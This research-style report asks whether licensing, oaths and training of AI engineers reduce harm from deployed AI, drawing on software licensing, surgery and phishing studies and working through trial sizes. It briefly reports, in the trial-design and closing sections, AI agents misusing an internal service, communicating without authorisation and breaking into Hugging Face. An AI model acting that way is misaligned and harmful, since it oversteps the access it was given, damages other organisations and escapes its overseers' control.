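The closest precedent is the licensing of software engineers. Parnas (2002) argued for it in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*. Software had replaced mechanical and electronic parts in products such as aircraft and medical devices, so people's safety could depend on whether the software was correct. In June 1998, Texas became the first US state to license software engineers.

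The ACM's council resolved in May 1999 that it was too early to license software engineers and that licensing wouldn't make software better or more reliable, according to Communications of the ACM. In June 2000, the ACM withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society, another professional body, because it felt the committee had become too closely associated with licensing. The council worried that people would take a licence as an assurance that an engineer could produce reliable software, when the field lacked the knowledge to give that assurance.

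An ACM task force chaired by Knight and Leveson added practical objections. The general engineering exam covered subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which most software engineers don't need. Examiners used only multiple-choice questions because candidates had taken legal action over subjective marking, and they typically updated an exam every three years. The exams also tested only minimal competence. An easy exam would do little for safety, but a hard one would exclude many people from a field already short of staff.

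The task force's most important objection was that nearly all states exempted engineers who worked for companies. Almost everyone who wrote safety-critical software was a company or government employee, so the law wouldn't have required them to get a licence.

Few people in Texas voluntarily got a software engineering licence. A search of the state board's website in May 2002 found 44 licensed software engineers, according to Communications of the ACM's *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers*. Its author, Bagert, had advised the board and knew of no evidence that companies had left the state, as opponents had feared. Kennedy and Vardi, two professors who had been sceptical from the start, concluded in Communications of the ACM's *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that licensing had had practically no effect, good or bad. None of their students had asked about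 it in four years.

Texas let people with at least 12 years' experience skip the exams. Most other applicants needed a specialist exam. NCEES, the council that writes engineering exams for state boards, first offered one in software in April 2013. It had 81 candidates over five sittings, and only 19 people registered for April 2018. NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates twice in a row. In February 2018, its board decided to drop the software exam after April 2019.

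IEEE-USA InSight says one obstacle to licensing software engineers was that candidates first had to pass the general engineering exam. The exemption that let most software engineers work without a licence probably mattered more.

This history is little evidence of whether Sharma's plan would work, because her licence would be compulsory for company employees. It does show how easily a licensing law could leave out the engineers it is meant to cover. If Congress copied the exemption for company employees, engineers at OpenAI and Google wouldn't need a licence. The Texas accounts also don't compare faults in software written by licensed and unlicensed engineers, so they can't show whether licensing made software safer.

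### What licensing does to quality and prices

Sharma credits licensing with helping to turn 19th-century medicine into a competent profession. But medical schools lengthened their courses, added basic science and hired full-time professors as part of the same reforms, so this history can't show how much licensing contributed.

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of licensing in other occupations. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) found that stricter state licensing of dentists raised prices but did not improve dental health, as measured in new US Air Force personnel. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) found that stricter licensing was associated with less competition and higher prices on an online platform for home services, but customers were no more satisfied. Satisfaction is a poor measure of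 safety, though, because a customer may not notice dangerous wiring.

*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) reports a more encouraging result, estimating that requiring midwives to have a licence reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%. US states and cities introduced rules for midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, so the study could separate the effect of licensing from general improvements in health.

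The results may differ because the midwifery laws set a minimum standard where there had been none, while the other two studies mainly compared stricter rules with looser ones. AI engineers have no licence today, so in that respect they are more like the midwives. But a midwife worked directly with her patient and could prevent some deaths by following known good practice. A first licence for AI engineers would therefore probably help most where developers get the basics wrong, as with the COVID-19 tools. It would help less at frontier laboratories, where even experts don't yet know how to prevent the most serious dangers.

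Licensed professionals also have a financial reason to keep competitors out. Sharma cites the complaint that US cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She thinks critics generalise too much from such cases. Even harsh critics, she notes, accept licensing where customers can't judge quality, which is often true of AI. Her proposal to balance the board's membership would help. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2015 that state licensing boards can face antitrust claims.

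### Oaths and certificates

An oath for AI engineers would not require legislation. TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* proposes a "Hinton Oath" modelled on the one new doctors take. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that some people consider the idea too simplistic to be useful.

Researchers have measured the effect of oaths on honesty, though not among AI engineers. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld et al., 2025) tested 21 oaths in a game where more than 21,000 people could earn more by evading tax. Ten of the oaths significantly improved compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The players took the oath just before choosing and knew which choice was honest, whereas an engineer might take an oath at graduation and face a much less clear decision ten years later, with a manager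 waiting for the answer.

The evidence on codes of ethics also suggests that a promise alone does little to change behaviour. The ACM's code made no significant difference in McNamara and colleagues' experiment, and Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which codes affected behaviour only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. A company that adopts an oath should therefore also decide what happens to a manager who tells someone to break it.

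Knight and Leveson report that the industry largely ignored earlier certificates for software professionals, and they doubt that employers would find a test of minimal competence useful except for junior jobs. An AI certificate would be more useful if it required something like Alenezi's planted-defect exercise, because employers could then see whether candidates have a skill the job requires.

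## Measuring whether a programme makes deployed systems safer

A planted-defect exercise can show that an engineer has a useful skill, but not that the people who use the engineer's product are safer. Showing that requires comparing the harm that reaches users with and without the programme. Researchers have made this comparison for surgery, and they have come close in a study of how hospital staff respond to fraudulent emails.

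### Team training and surgical deaths

The Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US military veterans, began training its surgical teams nationwide in 2006. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) examined whether fewer patients died after the training.

Each hospital prepared for two months and then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge each other about risks and to use a checklist to brief before each operation and debrief after it. Over the next year, the trainers interviewed each team by phone four times to coach it and check its progress. Some teams discovered during a briefing that the patient was on blood thinners or still needed clearance from a heart specialist.

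The study covered 182,409 operations at 108 hospitals and counted any death within 30 days. The death rate fell by 18% in a year at the 74 hospitals that trained, compared with 7% at the 34 that had not yet trained. If the trained hospitals would have improved by 7% anyway, training reduced the death rate by about 12%, since 0.82 ÷ 0.93 = 0.88. The death rate fell by about a further 0.5 per 1,000 operations for each quarter a hospital had been in the programme.

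This is better evidence than any study of AI developers provides. The data on deaths came from an existing national record, and the people who compiled it didn't know what the study was testing. The researchers also had a comparison group, because the programme reached hospitals at different times.

However, the order of training wasn't random. Regional directors ranked dates by how ready their hospitals were, and the hospitals that were ready to train may also have been readier to improve. The trained hospitals also started with a higher death rate, 17 per 1,000 operations against 15, and both groups ended at 14. Some of the trained hospitals may simply have been recovering from a bad year. When Neily and colleagues compared hospitals with similar starting rates and other characteristics, the decline was still about 50% greater with training. But this method can't correct for things nobody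 measured, such as an unusually energetic chief of surgery.

Later results are less clear. *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a review, describes a study by Forse and colleagues in which the death rate fell from 2.7% to 1% nine months after team training, then rose to 1.5% a year later. It also describes a trial by Duclos and colleagues that randomly assigned training and found no significant difference in deaths. The trial was too imprecise to show whether training reduced or increased deaths, and its result was compatible with a large effect in either direction.

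### The surgical checklist in Ontario

A checklist is much cheaper than a year of coaching. A 2009 World Health Organization study found that the in-hospital death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after hospitals introduced one. Hospitals in Ontario, Canada, then adopted checklists quickly as the provincial government prepared to publish how often each hospital used them.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgical outcomes in the three months before and the three months after 101 hospitals adopted checklists, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

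Hospitals may not have used the checklist properly. They reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but the Harvard researcher Lucian Leape doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues also point out that the province didn't require formal team training, which was part of most studies that found large benefits. But lack of training is only a partial explanation, because 97 of the 101 hospitals introduced the checklist with a special or educational programme.

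Canadian supporters of the checklist, writing for the health-care publisher Longwoods, objected to the study's methods and conclusions and feared that the study would harm patients. Some of them had helped hospitals adopt the checklist. Their objection has some merit if readers take the study to mean that checklists don't work. The study's results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That rules out a benefit as large as the WHO's, but not the 12% that team training may have achieved in the veterans' hospitals.

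Adding training and coaching to a surgical checklist doesn't guarantee a measurable benefit. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, includes a US programme with team training, monitoring and coaching in which deaths went from 0.9% to 1%, while infections after bowel surgery fell by about half. The study covered 6,935 operations, which was probably too few to detect a 12% change in deaths.

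### Phishing training at a hospital system

In phishing, an attacker sends a deceptive email to get someone to click on a link or reveal a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested two common kinds of training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. One was an online security course that the employees already had to take every year. The other was a lesson that appeared when an employee clicked on the link in a fake phishing email. The hospital system sent employees a fake email in each of eight months, and randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group that saw an error page instead.

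Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the control group. The wording of the email mattered far more. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. A company without a control group could easily credit training for a drop in clicks that came from sending an email that was easier to spot. Ho and colleagues found no link between how recently employees had completed the annual course and how often they clicked.

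People left more than half of the lessons within ten seconds and finished only 24%. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who saw one but didn't finish, though people who finish lessons may be more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training worked no better than an email warning of the consequences of clicking again. A reminder may therefore achieve much of what such training does, as the experiments on secure coding also suggested.

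### Which conditions AI companies share

| | Veterans' hospitals | Ontario hospitals | UC San Diego Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff received | A day of team training and a year of coaching | A checklist, usually with some education | An annual course, and a lesson after a mistake |
| When they used it | Before and after each operation | At each operation | Whenever a suspicious email arrived |
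| Comparison | Hospitals that hadn't yet trained | The same hospitals earlier | Randomly chosen employees without lessons |
| Result | Deaths fell 18%, against 7% without training | No significant fall in deaths | 1.7 percentage points fewer clicks |

The veterans' hospitals trained people who worked together, gave them a regular time to raise problems and kept checking on them for a year. Surgeons, who could delay an operation, trained with the nurses who might notice a reason to delay it. These are plausible reasons for the better result, but the three studies differ in too many ways to prove them.

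An AI company could copy most of this. Its engineers already work in teams, and they could hold a short briefing before each release. The manager who sets the launch date would have to attend both the training and the briefings, just as a surgeon needs to train with the nurses.

Measuring a programme's results would be harder for an AI company than for a hospital. A surgical team knows within 30 days whether its patient survived, whereas a fault in a model may surface months later in another company's product. Surgery also changed little between 2006 and 2008, while developers may get a more capable coding agent halfway through a study. Hospitals had a shared national record of deaths, and AI companies have no equivalent.

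### The search for evidence on deployed AI

As of December 2026, three searches of the research-paper site arXiv and two of the wider web had found no study linking developers' training or supervision to incidents in deployed AI systems. A search this short could have missed one, but the most comprehensive review of the field suggests that such studies are at least very rare. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) examined 161 studies of how companies try to develop AI responsibly. Of these, 106 used interviews and only two were controlled experiments.

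The nearest study, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026), analysed 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. Organisations' own monitoring had detected 24 of them. Of those 24, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the EU AI Act's rule on monitoring products after release, compared with 5.3% of the rest.

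The study doesn't show that monitoring prevents harm, because every case in it was an incident. The comparison is also partly circular. The researchers used how an incident came to light as one sign of compliance, so a company that detected its own incident was more likely to count as compliant. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general, and that the database probably misses incidents that companies found and fixed privately.

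Outside AI development, Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer security incidents. Incidents are the right kind of outcome to measure, but organisations that can afford more training can probably also afford better security software, which may explain some of the difference.

A simple comparison could also be biased in the opposite direction, making training look as if it caused incidents, if companies train their staff because something has gone wrong. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) includes training in its classification of how organisations respond to AI incidents.

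Public counts of incidents can't show whether a programme makes deployed systems safer either. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual report on AI. Developers may have become more careless, but people also used more AI, and journalists may have looked harder for failures. A fair comparison would need the number of incidents per team or per user.

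*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) says that organisations don't agree on what counts as an incident. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database includes near-harm. AI has no widely used system for recording near misses. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists late detection and the difficulty of encouraging disclosure among the obstacles.

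Companies may have better data. Deng and colleagues found that developers increasingly record failures and users' complaints in internal databases, so a large company could run a proper test without waiting for a public register.

### Designing a trial

Suppose a company wants to know whether to train its engineers or give them the power to hold a release. It could randomly assign a quarter of its teams to get the training, a quarter the power, a quarter both and a quarter neither. This could help settle whether engineers mainly lack knowledge, as Griffin's interviews suggest, or power, as Vlasceanu and colleagues argue. The company could use every team to estimate the effect of each measure, since half the teams would have the training and half would have the power. To detect an effect of the same size from the two reinforcing each other, it would need about four times as many teams.

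The main outcome should be the number of faults above a set severity that reach users, that investigators trace to a team's work, and that the programme could plausibly prevent. A course on harmful outputs, for example, wouldn't prevent infrastructure problems. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that these were the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's cloud services for language models. The company should also track how much each team releases, because a team can reduce its faults by shipping less.

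The company should assign whole teams, as Plemmons and colleagues did with laboratories. Teams that review each other's code should go into the same group. A small laboratory where everyone works on one product may be unable to do this. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with trials where the partner organisation has only one group to study. Several companies could solve this problem by running a trial together.

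A company that doesn't want to deny any team the programme can introduce it in waves. A company with 120 teams could draw lots and train 30 each quarter. The veterans' hospitals also trained in stages, but not by lottery, so the readiest may have gone first. Each quarter, the company should compare trained teams with those still waiting, so that any other change, such as a new coding agent, affects both groups. No comparison group remains once the last wave has trained, so the company should leave enough time between the first and last waves to see whether the benefit fades, as it partly did in Forse's study.

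Before the trial starts, the company should publish what it will count and how it will analyse the results. Otherwise, it could measure ten outcomes and report only the one that improved. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* recommends this for trials of AI systems and notes that AI conferences don't require it. The plan should also define a single incident, because the definition can change the result. Sidhu and colleagues ask when one incident ends and another begins. For example, OpenAI's agents misused an internal service in June 2026 and broke into Hugging Face in July, which could count as one incident or two.

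The people who grade the faults shouldn't know which teams had the programme, so someone else can first remove team names and dates from the reports. Kharma's study may have lacked this safeguard. The teams will still know whether they had the programme, and people often work more carefully when they think someone is studying them. Giving the other teams an equally long course on an unrelated subject would make the comparison fairer.

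### Why more reports can be good news

A trial should also count near misses, which are hazards that someone caught before they harmed anyone. They are more common than harm and can reveal a problem earlier. But engineers will hide them if a report can damage their careers, so the company should keep reports out of performance reviews. UC San Diego Health similarly assured employees that clicking on a fake email wouldn't affect their employment.

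Engineers may report more hazards after training because they notice more of them. Suppose a team creates 20 hazards a quarter and reports five. After training, it creates 15 and reports nine. Reports have risen by 80%, although the team creates 25% fewer hazards and the number that go unreported has fallen from 15 to six. A manager who looked only at the number of reports would wrongly conclude that the training had made safety worse.

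To tell the difference, the company needs to know what share of hazards the team catches. It could plant ten harmless faults in the team's work. If the team reports six, it is catching about 60%, which suggests that its nine real reports came from about 15 hazards (9 ÷ 0.6). The estimate of 15 will be too low if planted faults are easier to spot than real ones.

Better detection can also distort the count of faults that reach users. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. If trained engineers are more likely to report faults after release, their products will look worse. The company should therefore monitor every team's products in the same way and have independent reviewers examine a random sample of released work.

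### How many teams a trial needs

Let *a* be the number of faults per team per year without the programme, and *b* the number with it. The number of team-years each group needs is

*n* = 7.84 × (*a* + *b*) / (*a* − *b*)²

A team-year is one team followed for one year. The formula assumes that faults occur independently at a steady rate, so their count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. After *n* team-years in each group, the difference between the two measured rates has a variance of (*a* + *b*)/*n*. A study has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level if that difference is 2.8 times its standard error, and 2.8² = 7.84.

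Suppose teams normally release two faults a year and the company hopes to detect a 30% fall, to 1.4:

*n* = 7.84 × 3.4 / 0.6² ≈ 74 team-years per group

Severe incidents are much rarer. If a team has 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years, a 30% fall would take it to 0.035:

*n* = 7.84 × 0.085 / 0.015² ≈ 2,960 team-years per group

Smaller effects require far larger trials, as these figures show:

| Fall the trial should detect | Team-years per group at 2 faults a year | Team-years per group at 0.05 severe incidents a year |
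|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 | 940 |
| 30% | 74 | 2,960 |
| 12%, the estimate for surgical team training | 510 | 20,500 |

Faults in the same team aren't really independent. One badly designed component can fail repeatedly, and some teams are always more careful than others. To allow for this, a researcher can multiply *n* by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of months the trial follows each team and *ρ* is the correlation between one month's faults and another's in the same team. If the trial lasts 12 months and the correlation is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.55. The 74 team-years become about 115, and the 2,960 become about 4,590. The figure for severe incidents may be too high, because incidents that rare are probably less correlated unless they share a cause.

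Following fewer teams for longer helps less than it seems. With two years of follow-up, the multiplier rises to 2.15, so the company would need 80 teams, or about 160 team-years, per group. It could recover some of the lost precision by adjusting for each team's faults in the year before the trial.

A trial with 115 teams in each group is realistic only for a very large company or several working together. Supervision is easier to test, because a company can assign a review to individual code changes. If one change in 1,000 causes a fault that reaches users, and an extra review prevents 30% of those faults, the same formula gives about 148,000 changes per group. Anthropic's main repository receives more than 30,000 changes a day, so it would supply both groups within ten days. The company would then have to wait for the faults to appear, and allow for changes that affect each other. People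 couldn't review that many changes, so the company could use an AI reviewer, or limit the trial to risky changes and run it for longer.

### Why disasters can't be the main outcome

In both examples with a 30% fall, the trial has to observe about 250 events, roughly 148 without the programme and 104 with it. If the events are rarer, the trial still needs the same number, so it has to follow more teams for longer. If the AI industry had one disaster every ten years, collecting 250 would take 2,500 years. Nobody should want evidence that requires 250 disasters, and the technology would have changed beyond recognition long before the trial ended.

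Disasters are rare, so a trial must use more common events, such as moderate faults or near misses, as a proxy for them. Companies should still investigate every severe incident in detail, but a few cases can't show whether a programme has changed how often such incidents happen.

### What would validate a proxy measure

A useful proxy must at least predict harm. If teams that miss more planted faults later release more real ones, the planted-fault score is some evidence about safety. But this correlation doesn't show that raising the score will reduce harm.

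Completing a checklist may be a poor proxy for safety. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the odds of death fell by 77% after it introduced a checklist, but only among patients whose staff had completed it fully. But Ontario's hospitals reported near-universal use without a comparable fall in deaths. Staff may be least likely to finish a checklist when a patient is already in danger, which would make completion look more protective than it is.

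Better evidence would come from several randomised trials that measured both the proxy and harm. Suppose one programme raises the share of planted faults that teams catch by 10 percentage points, another by 20 and another by 30. If the programmes that raise it most also reduce real faults most, a company could reasonably use planted faults to judge the next programme. Security quizzes, which belong to the learning level in Kirkpatrick's model, look doubtful by this standard. Ho and colleagues cite several studies in which training improved scores but made little difference to how employees handled emails in their own inboxes.

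A company would also have to keep testing the proxy after it started rewarding teams for scoring well on it. Engineers might learn to recognise planted faults, or report trivial near misses to meet a target. If scores kept rising while the number of faults reaching users stayed the same, the company should stop using the proxy.

A proxy that works for ordinary faults may fail for disasters, because the causes can differ. An engineer who is good at finding login bugs won't necessarily stop an AI agent that is attacking another company. Timed, unannounced drills would measure the ability to stop such an attack more closely. Investigators could then check whether the teams involved in real incidents had done badly in earlier drills, and whether near misses had the same causes as the incidents that followed. Unauthorised communication between agents, which preceded the break-in at Hugging Face,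 is a good candidate to count as a near miss. But one case can't validate it, and companies would need to share data on many more incidents to learn how often such behaviour precedes serious harm.
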